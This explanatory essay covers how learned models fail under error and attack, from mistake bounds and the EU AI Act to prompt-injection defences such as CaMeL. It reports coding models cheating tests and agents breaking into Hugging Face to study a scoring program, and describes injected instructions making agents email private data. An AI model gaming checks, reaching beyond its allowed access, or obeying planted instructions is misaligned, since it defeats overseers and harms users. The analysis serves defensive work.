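The number of mistakes rises when no rule is perfect. Suppose the best available rule makes k mistakes. For the harder sets of rules, a fixed procedure then makes on the order of √(Tk) mistakes, while one that makes random choices makes roughly k + √T. With T = 10,000 and k = 100, that is about 1,000 mistakes against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. An adversary can predict which cases a fixed procedure will test, so it helps to pick test cases at random.

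Defenders can sometimes also choose the order of the cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) gives the example of a company that interviews some of its job applicants to learn which features of an application matter. The paper proves that, if one of the possible rules is right, the number of mistakes over n cases either stays constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly like √n, or grows in proportion to n. For 10,000 applications, log n is about 9 and √n is 100. Choosing the order can therefore help a great deal, but for some sets of rules mistakes still grow roughly like √n, and for the worst sets the company never learns to choose well.

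A record that leaves out one kind of error can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a payment model refuses 2,000 payments, 500 of which were legitimate. The bank's fraud records contain none of those 500 errors, and a model that the bank retrains only on approved payments may go on making them. The bank could look for these errors by letting through a random 1 percent of the payments it would have refused, but this feedback costs more when each fraud costs more. About 15 of those 20 payments would be fraudulent, so at $50 each the experiment would cost about $750. At $50,000 each it would cost about $750,000, and few banks would run it.

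### The low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), has made the most precise case for relying on correction. He calls a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

In that situation, he argues, developers needn't foresee the difficult inputs. After the model makes its decisions, they judge the results and train it on them. When the world changes, the model does badly for a while and then adapts. Since each decision matters little, the period of bad decisions does little harm. The remaining difficulty is mostly in judging the results correctly.

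The formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any single decision can gain or lose, and k is the number of decisions the model makes before developers have trained it on the outcome of the current one. The aim is for the model to fall short of one that does what people want by no more than a constant times

ρk√T.

For a million decisions worth at most $1 each, with retraining that lags by 10 decisions, the limit is $1 × 10 × 1,000 = $10,000, or one cent per decision, leaving out the constant. If retraining lags by 1,000 decisions, the limit is $1 million, which is no better than getting every decision wrong. So the guarantee depends heavily on delay, and it offers little assurance for a model that runs for a short time.

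The product ρk is the possible loss before retraining catches up, and it closely resembles the loss-before-correction formula with a success rate of 100 percent. That rate is the right pessimistic assumption because a model may get nearly all of its inputs wrong after they change suddenly. Counting only the attacks, the loss is $1,000 in the spam example and $150 million in the monthly payments example, so spam filtering easily passes this test and large payments fail.

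The argument rests on several assumptions.

- No small group of decisions can do great or irreversible harm. This also rules out a model that could quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of people's control.
- The feedback rewards the right behaviour on the cases that actually arise. Christiano admits that nobody can compute the true value of a decision whose effects appear only years later, and would settle for the best judgement available at the time.
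- Retraining keeps up with deployment.
- Training works. Mathematicians have proved a limit of this kind for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution. Neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects them to behave similarly and would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

He proposes the low-stakes case as a smaller problem that researchers can solve first, and doesn't claim that the first assumption holds for AI in general. He also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. A society could put so many safeguards on its AI systems that every large change took thousands of small steps, and things could still go badly if nobody understood the steps.

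For many present uses of learned models, though, the first assumption looks reasonable, since one misfiled newsletter doesn't matter. The argument is then more a test that a defender can apply than a research programme, and the second assumption is the most likely to fail.

### Perception, judgement and prediction

Whether good feedback exists depends on what the model has to decide. In his talk *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides applications into three groups.

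- Perception includes recognising songs and faces, turning speech into text and reading medical scans. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a model can learn from clear answers. Narayanan sees genuine and rapid progress here.
- Automating judgement includes detecting spam and hate speech, and grading essays. Reasonable people disagree about the right answer, so some error is inevitable, but the models are improving.
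- Predicting social outcomes includes forecasting who will commit another crime or do well in a job. Narayanan calls these uses "fundamentally dubious".

Zhao treats spam as a noisy problem, Narayanan as a matter of judgement, and security researchers as a contest. All three are right, and a filter has to cope with these problems at the same time.

Narayanan's doubts about the last group rest mainly on a competition in which 457 researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. They had about 13,000 pieces of information on each family, but the best models did hardly better than a linear formula with four variables. He reports a similar result for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS used 137 features and was right 65 percent of the time, while a formula using only age and number of earlier offences was right 67 percent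 of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, which Narayanan wrote with his colleague Sayash Kapoor, explains that such outcomes have no ground truth when the model decides because they haven't happened yet. A layoff or one emergency room visit can change a person's life in ways that no data set captures.

The outcome being in the future can't be the whole explanation, since weather forecasts concern the future too. Forecasters get a clear answer every day for every forecast, and their forecasts don't change the weather. A court that uses COMPAS may wait years to learn whether someone reoffends, and it learns this only for the people it releases. Narayanan points out that the records show arrests, not crimes. This biases the measure, and a model can score well partly by predicting whom the police will arrest. These problems add to the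 difficulty of predicting people's lives.

Collins (2026) objects in *Narayanan and Kapoor’s AI Snake Oil*, a review of the book that grew out of the talk, that weak predictions can still be useful. For two of the six outcomes in the competition, the best models explained about 20 percent of the variation. Suppose a school wants to help the tenth of its pupils who need it most. If it picks a tenth of its pupils at random, it will find about 10 percent of those in need. Collins estimates that a model of that quality would find close to 30 percent. He also faults the book for not recommending simple, open formulas such as the one based on age and earlier offences. The talk did recommend them, on the grounds that they are about as accurate as AI in most cases and far more transparent.

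Collins seems right that a poor predictor can be better than none. Whether to deploy one depends on how its errors affect people, and an unneeded offer of tutoring is much less serious than a wrongful stay in jail.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis more than their views. They still mostly distrust predictive AI in their 2024 book, but Collins found them surprisingly positive about generative AI such as chatbots. They describe their older work, in an index of their essays called *at a glance*, as being about dubious applications already in use, and their current project, AI as Normal Technology, as more forward-looking. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan rejects the label of AI sceptic and expects AI to transform intellectual work over decades.

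*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint paper (Kapoor, 2025), predicts that models will reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but remain unsuitable for deployment in high-assurance settings until at least 2029, because rare errors will persist. Defenders also get the least feedback on rare errors.

### Models that game the check

The main objection to relying on feedback is that a model trained on a check learns to satisfy the check even where the check is flawed. For example, even without an outside attacker, a model can learn to exploit the helper that scores its answers.

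Suppose a developer trains a coding model on tasks with automatic tests. In 2 percent of its attempts, the model cheats by writing a program that just returns the answers the tests check for, and these programs always pass. On easy tasks, it also writes a correct program half the time, so cheats make up about 4 percent of the passes. On very hard tasks, it writes a correct program only 1 percent of the time, so cheats make up two thirds of the passes. A pass is therefore less reliable feedback on harder tasks. Training on the passes from very hard tasks mostly teaches the model to cheat, while the pass rate the developer watches goes up.

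METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimates varied this much even though METR had designed the tasks so that a program could score them.

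Zhao recommends placing the check outside the learner, because a model that grades its own work will miss errors caused by weaknesses it still has when grading. A compiler is one such outside check. But an outside check helps only as long as the model can't cheat it or gain access to it. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Christiano's first assumption rules out this kind of interference with the training process, so his argument doesn't cover systems capable of it.

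The developer can add a second check, such as having people read a sample of the outputs, and never use its results for training. If the developer does train on them, the model can learn to get past the readers as well. Reading takes time, so the sample will be small. If 1 percent of outputs are cheats, and people read 1 percent of all outputs and recognise every cheat among them, they catch on average one cheat per 10,000 outputs, by which time about a hundred have gone through. The total damage is ten cents if each cheat does as much harm as a spam message in the example above, and $5 million if each releases a $50,000 payment.

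## The view that the cost of a mistake decides

Safety engineers first consider how much damage an error can do. They think average accuracy is the wrong standard wherever a single error can kill someone or cause other irreversible damage. Even fast feedback comes too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong drug, and a model can recommend that drug even when nobody is attacking it.

Suppose two models each read 1,000 scans for cancer. The first makes ten errors, each of which sends a healthy person for a second scan. The second makes five errors, all missed tumours. The second model is more accurate, at 99.5 percent against 99 percent, but hardly any hospital should prefer it.

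### What safety means for a learned model

Kush Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, written at IBM, defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. The definition uses three terms:

- A harm is an unwanted outcome whose cost exceeds some threshold. A garbled word in a text message falls below it.
- Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. A 1 percent chance of losing $50,000 is a risk of $500.
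- Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more knowledge could in principle remove. A bank that starts lending in a country where it has no records faces this.

Varshney treats ignorance separately from probability because many harmful outcomes occur in rare or unexpected conditions, though some decision theorists argue that probabilities can express ignorance as well.

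Developers usually train a model h by minimising its average loss on m past cases,

(1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where L measures how far the prediction h(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. Varshney accepts that this deals with risk, but it ignores uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether future cases will resemble past ones. Where past cases are scarce, the model's answer depends on assumptions built into the learning method and hardly at all on evidence. The loss L also usually treats equal prediction errors as equally bad, although the human cost may be trivial for one patient and fatal for another.

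Averages are also less informative when a model makes few decisions. A news site that makes a million choices with a 1 percent error rate will almost certainly get between 9,700 and 10,300 wrong. A clinic that uses an equally accurate model on ten patients has about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong diagnosis.

### Type A and Type B applications

Varshney concludes that applications fall into two types. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, list their characteristics.

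| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of an error | Harmful, such as death or injury | Less costly, such as financial or information losses |
| Timing | Immediate or near-term | Long-term and hypothetical |
| Uncertainty | Many sources | Less, thanks to very large data sets and room to experiment |
| Examples | Medical robots, self-driving cars, power grids, loan approval, sentencing and parole | Web advertising, media recommendation, spam filtering |

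Developers can concentrate on minimising average error for Type B, but for Type A they also have to look for ways to reduce uncertainty and limit harm. Varshney saw no prior reason why errors with serious consequences and high uncertainty should go together, but found that they usually do.

They are less closely linked when someone is attacking, because even a spam filter's very large data set is a poor guide to the spammers' next messages. The treatment of money is also awkward. Financial losses count as less serious, so the theft of $50,000 from a company might belong in Type B, while the refusal of a $5,000 loan belongs in Type A because it can change the applicant's life. That makes sense if safety means the safety of people, but a bank would need a different scale for its own losses.

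The type also depends on the use rather than the technique. Varshney puts speech transcription in Type B, but hospital dictation would belong in Type A.

### Four strategies from engineering

Varshney takes four strategies from other branches of engineering and looks for their equivalents in machine learning.

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when an airship builder does without hydrogen. For models, Varshney suggests using ones that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome. This may lower accuracy on familiar data. It can also prevent gaming, as when a school ignores the number of books in a household.
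- Safety reserves allow for conditions worse than expected, like a bridge built to carry more than its planned load. A developer can choose the model whose largest shortfall from the best achievable result, across all plausible conditions, is smallest.
- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, as an electrical circuit does when a fuse blows. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person.
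- Procedural safeguards include audits, operator training and warnings. Varshney also recommends publishing code and data so that outsiders can find hazards, though this would help attackers too.

The second strategy can lead to a different choice of model. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 1 percent at one hospital and 3 percent at another. One model errs on 1 percent of patients at the first hospital and 9 percent at the second, while another errs on 4 percent at both. If 90 percent of the training data come from the first hospital, the first model has the lower average error, 1.8 percent against 4. But its largest shortfall from the lowest achievable rate is 6 percentage points, against 3 for the second model, so a developer who doesn't know which hospital will use the model should choose the second.

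### When to act on a prediction

How sure should a model be before the defender acts on its warning? Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the case may be harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting is cheaper when

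p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1 percent, if a false negative is 100 times as bad as a false positive, and rises to about 99 percent if the reverse is true.

For example, say a bank loses $50,000 when it lets a fraudulent transfer through and $500 in goodwill when it refuses a genuine one. It handles 10,000 transfers, and its model sorts them correctly by risk:

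- 9,000 have a 0.1 percent chance of being fraudulent.
- 900 have a 2 percent chance.
- 100 have a 60 percent chance.

The bank should then expect 87 frauds. It could refuse transfers above the 50 percent threshold or above the 1 percent threshold. It could also phone the customer before deciding, which costs $100 and, we assume for now, always reveals the truth. A call is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss from approving and the expected loss from refusing, which is true when p is between 0.2 percent ($100/$50,000) and 80 percent (1 − $100/$500).

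| Rule | Genuine transfers refused | Frauds let through | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse above 50 percent | 40 | 27 | 99.3 percent | $1.37 million |
| Refuse above 1 percent | 922 | 9 | 90.7 percent | $911,000 |
| Phone between 0.2 and 80 percent | 0 | 9 | 99.9 percent | $550,000, including $100,000 for calls |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 1 percent produces 14 times as many errors but cuts the cost by a third. A bank that judged the rules by accuracy would choose the more expensive one. The phone calls help even more, because the bank no longer has to turn away 922 honest customers to stop the frauds.

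However, this depends on the staff who make the calls. They handle 78 of the 87 frauds, and each one they miss costs $50,000. If they miss more than about 9 percent of those 78, the bank would do better to refuse all 1,000 transfers without phoning anyone.

The system also needs a rule for when to refer a case to a person. Varshney points out that classifiers usually report the least confidence near the boundary between two answers, so developers tend to refer those cases. This works where training data are plentiful, but where there are none, the boundary's location is mostly a guess. An input unlike any in the training data can then look safe just because it is far from that boundary. Varshney would therefore refer rare combinations of features whatever the model's confidence. This might catch an attacker's strange input that the model confidently accepts, which a rule based on low confidence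 would miss.

### Ten attacks in a million events

When harmful cases are rare, even a very accurate model will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's network records a million events in a day, ten of which are attacks. A detector catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless events. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 101 is real. This detector is 99.9 percent accurate, which is less than the 99.999 percent accuracy of a detector that never raised an alarm.

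People who overlook how rare the attacks are commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a similar case, assuming a small computer installation that logged 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of the alarms were real. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, the share fell to about 2 percent.

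The share of attacks the detector caught mattered much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58 percent of alarms were still real when the detector caught only 70 percent of intrusions. In an earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson also says that the two rates are linked, because a detector that treats more events as suspicious catches more intrusions but also flags more harmless activity.

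This is a problem for the threshold rule, which sets a low threshold when the stakes are high and so gives staff a great many false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how computer security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations and other plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Attackers can exploit this loss of faith. According to Axelsson, security specialists have long known that the best time to get past a building's alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

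On cost alone, a detector can be good enough even if only one alarm in 101 is real. That is the break-even point when a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If each investigation costs $50, the company spends about $50,000 a day to stop ten attacks, which is worthwhile if the average attack would cost it more than about $5,000. But at ten minutes per alarm, it needs 21 people working eight-hour days, and they have to keep taking every alarm seriously when about 99% are false.

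*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that include a waiting time, as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. To see why waiting can help, suppose the million events are user sessions and the company acts only on a second alarm from the same session. If alarms are independent, each one multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000, so two alarms raise them from about 1 in 100,000 to 10 to 1. Real alarms are less independent than that, since a harmless program that sets off the detector once will probably do so again. Waiting also gives the intruder time, which is acceptable if the company can restore its files from a backup but not if the intruder can shut down a ventilator.

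### When the attacker picks the error

The bank expected to pay $550,000 if thieves didn't adapt to the model. But thieves prefer transfers that the bank doesn't check. If they learn to make all 87 frauds look like the lowest-risk transfers, the bank will approve every one and lose $4.35 million. Once it notices, it can phone everyone in that group, but that would still cost about $908,000.

Attackers also choose the most valuable targets. Suppose 99 percent of a bank's payments are for $100 and 1 percent are for $50,000, so the average is $599. If refusing a genuine payment costs $50, a bank that bases its threshold on the average payment would refuse any payment with more than a 7.7 percent chance of being fraudulent. A $50,000 payment with a 5 percent chance of being fraudulent would get through, even though the expected loss is $2,500.

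The rule can handle this if the bank uses the size of each payment instead of the average. The threshold for a $50,000 payment then drops to 0.1 percent. But the threshold for a $100 payment is 33 percent, so a thief can split the $50,000 into 500 small payments that face much weaker checks. The bank therefore has to add up losses by account or by recipient, and even then the rule relies on a probability that the thief tries to distort. Someone who thinks the attacker's gain should come first can fairly say that the defender can't know the cost of an error before knowing who will choose it.

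### When small losses add up

Type B errors may also cause serious harm that is easy to miss. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider a biased advertising model that shows someone a lower-paying job, and a spam filter that blocks an important message. They accept that these errors could eventually harm someone but don't treat such delayed and hypothetical effects as safety issues.

Some of these effects become real at a large scale. If a mail provider handles a billion genuine messages a day and hides one in 10,000, it hides 100,000 messages a day. If one in a thousand of those is a job offer or a hospital appointment, about 100 people a day miss something important. A defender of the division could reply that minimising average error is still the right approach to many small losses, and that retraining can keep the total down, as in Christiano's low-stakes argument. This works for errors that are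 discovered, but few people will discover and report that a job offer was hidden from them.

Small errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 1 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model and data, 1 percent of good applicants can't borrow from any of them. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so no lender would notice the difference from its own records.

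### How European law classifies by stakes

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also sorts uses mainly by the harm they could do. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under certain conditions, a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but its provider has to document its assessment that the system qualifies.

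Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. Article 15 also requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they think researchers have neglected.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.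 The exemption gives a provider some reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the system harder to attack.

The amendment also ties the product rules more closely to the harm a failure would cause. A component used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. High-risk systems that meet the conditions of the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products will count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

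The Act therefore deals with attacks mainly after it has classified a system, which is a weakness if the purpose is to decide where a model is safe to use. The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists as high-risk the systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, but it excludes those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A bank's face check at login is excluded, although thieves have a reason to fool it.

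Lawmakers can reasonably reply that a regulator can tell what a system is for before anyone uses it, whereas the number and skill of its attackers may change from month to month. The exclusion also makes some sense in a law concerned with the rights of the people a system judges, since a genuine customer who fails the face check can usually log in another way. But if the check accepts a thief, the thief may be able to empty the customer's account.

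## The view that the system around the model decides

A bank can control how much a thief gains from fooling its face check. If the check opens the whole account, the thief can empty it. If the check shows only the balance, and a transfer to a new recipient also needs the customer's registered phone, the customer loses some privacy but no money.

On this fourth view, a decision problem has no fixed class, because the designer can change who may submit inputs, what an output can set off, and what somebody checks before it takes effect. Suppose thieves make 1,000 attempts a month on the face check, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs the bank $5,000, so it loses $50,000 a month. The bank can reduce that loss even if the model still accepts 1 percent of attempts. If it accepts logins only from registered phones, and thieves can then manage only 50 attempts, the average loss falls to $2,500.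 If it also caps transfers at $500 a day and customers notice the theft within the day, the average loss falls to $250.

### When a robust model pays for itself

The bank could instead buy a robust model, one trained to stay accurate when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies shouldn't. Training a robust model can take from 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they do without the many weak correlations that help an ordinary model on average but that an attacker can exploit.

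Their comparison uses five quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the normal model.
- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- p is the share of all predictions that someone attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds. The robust model treats an attacked input like any other, so it errs on a share 1 − A + z of both kinds. The expected costs per prediction are then

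normal model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

Switching to the robust model saves cₐp(A − z) on attacks and adds cₙ(1 − p)z in ordinary errors. It pays if the saving is larger, which means that

z < cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

(The simplified equation printed in the paper lacks a factor of z in one term, but the paper's worked example agrees with this result.)

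The right-hand side is the normal model's accuracy multiplied by the attacks' share of the total stakes. Suppose the normal model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of its predictions are attacked. If all errors cost the same, attacks make up 1 percent of the stakes, and a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If an attacked error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, attacks make up about half of the stakes and the limit rises to about 48 points, so a robust model that was right only 48 percent of the time would still have a slightly lower total cost of error.

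| Share of predictions attacked | Largest worthwhile loss of accuracy, equal costs | The same, if an attacked error costs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.95 points | 48 points |
| 0.1 percent | 0.095 points | 8.6 points |
| 0.01 percent | 0.0095 points | 0.94 points |

The advice to most companies therefore depends heavily on the cost ratio, and Raff and colleagues admit that equal costs are unrealistic. When a bank mistakenly lends to the wrong person, the borrower may repay the money or a court may recover it. But a thief will have moved the money to a country that doesn't cooperate, so the two losses can differ by orders of magnitude.

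Other assumptions matter too. Assuming that every attack beats the normal model is deliberately pessimistic, and the paper cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most a third of the time. At a 33 percent success rate, the limits in the top row fall to about 0.28 and 14 points. Assuming that attackers gain nothing extra against a robust model errs toward optimism. The calculation also keeps p the same whichever model the bank uses, although thieves may well move to an easier bank.

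The inequality leaves out the cost of training. Suppose every error costs $10 and the robust model is half a point less accurate, which is within the 0.95-point limit. It then saves 4.5 cents per prediction. If the normal model costs $1,000 to train and the robust one costs 100 times as much, the bank needs 2.2 million predictions to recover the extra $99,000, and another 2.2 million each time it retrains.

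Raff and colleagues also say that a robust model helps most where the normal model is least accurate. Their equation implies the opposite, since the limit on z rises with A. With a higher starting accuracy, the robust model gets more of the attacked cases right.

### Changing the share of attacks

The bottom row of the table is the best argument for this view. If the bank can cut attacks from 1 percent of predictions to 0.01 percent, a robust model has to come within a point of the normal one to be worth using, even when attacked errors cost 100 times more. Raff and colleagues propose several ways to reduce p without changing the model.

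- Signed data protect against poisoning. Once someone has labelled a training example, the system signs the example and its label together with a cryptographic key, and any later change to either makes the signature fail. An attacker can still tamper with an example before it reaches the labellers, or get hired as a labeller. Both routes affect only new data, so the defender can go back to an earlier copy.
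- Restricted access means asking for a credit card, a key or some other credential before the model will answer. A hand-written rule alongside the model can serve the same purpose. The barrier has to be harder to beat than the model, or the attacker will simply go through it.
- Expiring predictions exploit the time an attack takes to build. If the defender replaces the model every quarter, an attack that someone perfected on the old model may fail on the new one. This does little against a thief who needs only an afternoon.
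- Random audits put a ceiling on p. If careful checks of 300 randomly chosen predictions turn up no attacks, the defender can be 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than 1 percent of the total.

At a cost ratio of 100, a ceiling of 1 percent isn't low enough to rule out a robust model. Lowering it to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 clean audits, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each, and the auditors have to be able to recognise an attack. Audits also help because they can include payments the model refused, which ordinary feedback never covers.

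Raff and colleagues also sort attacks by how much companies should worry about them. They consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company. They consider white-box attacks impractical because, for example, someone with enough access to secretly alter a hospital's scans could simply alter the patient's record. They think differential privacy can largely deal with attempts to extract private training data, by adding randomness so that no answer reveals much about any one person. That leaves evasion by attackers with partial knowledge as the realistic threat. They describe these ratings as judgements. The ratings fit a model on a bank's own servers better than one on a customer's phone.

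Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for some organisations, based partly on eight reported attacks they reviewed. These organisations include governments, banks and companies that supply models for other companies' products. Antivirus software also needs robust models, since anyone can install a copy and study it. They add that as companies close their other security holes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

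Restricting access works less well when the people with a reason to game the model are its legitimate users. A lender can demand identification, but it can't turn away everyone who wants a loan.

### Three powers that an agent should not combine

With AI agents, the designer has even less control over who submits inputs. If an agent reads its owner's mail, anyone with the address can send it instructions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 percent of such attacks, and writes that in web security 95 percent is "very much a failing grade". An attacker who can keep trying will probably get past such a filter before long.

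Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, recommends limiting what the agent can do. In his view, an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

Removing any one of the three powers breaks the attack. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't give orders, and without an outside channel the data can't leave. The outside channel is hard to close completely, because an agent can pass information to whoever runs a website just by loading an image or showing its user a link. One tool may also supply all three powers. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector could read public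 comments that anyone can write, open private projects and publish changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three powers within a session: processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty memory. An agent that needs all three powers shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. The third power is broader than Willison's, so the rule covers an attacker who wants to delete files as well as one who wants to copy them.

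Meta gives some hypothetical designs:

| Agent | Power that the designer limits | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Acting | The user confirms every booking and payment, and the agent opens only links that trusted sources return |
| Web research assistant | Private data | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's saved logins |
| Coding agent on a company's own systems | Untrusted input | A filter admits data according to who wrote them |

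An agent may also exchange one power for another partway through a session. It could browse the web first and then open the company's files, provided it permanently loses its outside channel before opening them. A hidden instruction from a web page may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send the files anywhere.

The rule counts powers without measuring them, which makes it easy to apply but crude. An agent that can send one fixed message to one address counts as communicating externally, just like an agent that can write to anybody. Agents with two powers can still do damage. The web research assistant could fill in thousands of forms with spam, and the coding agent could wipe a database by mistake. Meta says the rule doesn't cover spam, agents' own errors or excessive privileges.

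### Planning without reading the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a more precise approach. It lets an agent keep all three powers but prevents untrusted text from deciding how it uses them, such as text in meeting notes that a user has asked it to find, summarize and email to a colleague. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that this work from Google DeepMind ended two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL builds on his earlier idea of using two language models, one that plans and one that reads.

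1. The planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the notes, summarise them and send the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. For the summary, the interpreter hands the notes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the result without showing it to the planning model.
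4. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper on the design, explains, the interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks those labels against fixed policies. It can then block the action or, as TechSpot reports, ask the user to confirm it.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it and write something odd in the summary. But the model can't send mail, and the program has no step for forwarding it. Computer scientists call this control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can influence which planned branch the program takes but can't add a new one. The labels address a second danger, that the planned steps stay the same but deliver private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

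Neither protection ensures that the summary is true. CaMeL would give little help to the recruiter whose language model scores CVs, because the candidate's hidden text can raise the score without adding a step to the program, which then uses the score as planned. The design protects an agent's actions much better than its judgements, so it helps a mail assistant more than a lender.

Small leaks can also remain. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents and information flow, points out that most systems of this kind allow at least one bit to leak per run, for instance through whether a program finishes. One bit is usually harmless, but an attacker who could choose which bit leaks and repeat the run could learn a six-digit code in twenty runs.

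In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report that in earlier tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for agents, CaMeL was much more secure than several lighter defences and lost comparatively little usefulness. To study what happens when several CaMeL agents work together, they built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database to send the details to an outside address as well.

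The first two agents followed their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its written request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent then added a step and emailed the details to the outsider. The system failed even though every agent had followed the rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a system, even if each agent has it individually.

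Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran it individually, and 0.0 percent with the separate channels. The last version completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to shrink as the underlying model improved and was modest for the strongest models. That is a good sign for the approach, since robust classifiers usually lose accuracy permanently. A result of 0.0 percent on a fixed set of attacks doesn't prove that no attack exists, so the guarantee has to come from the design.

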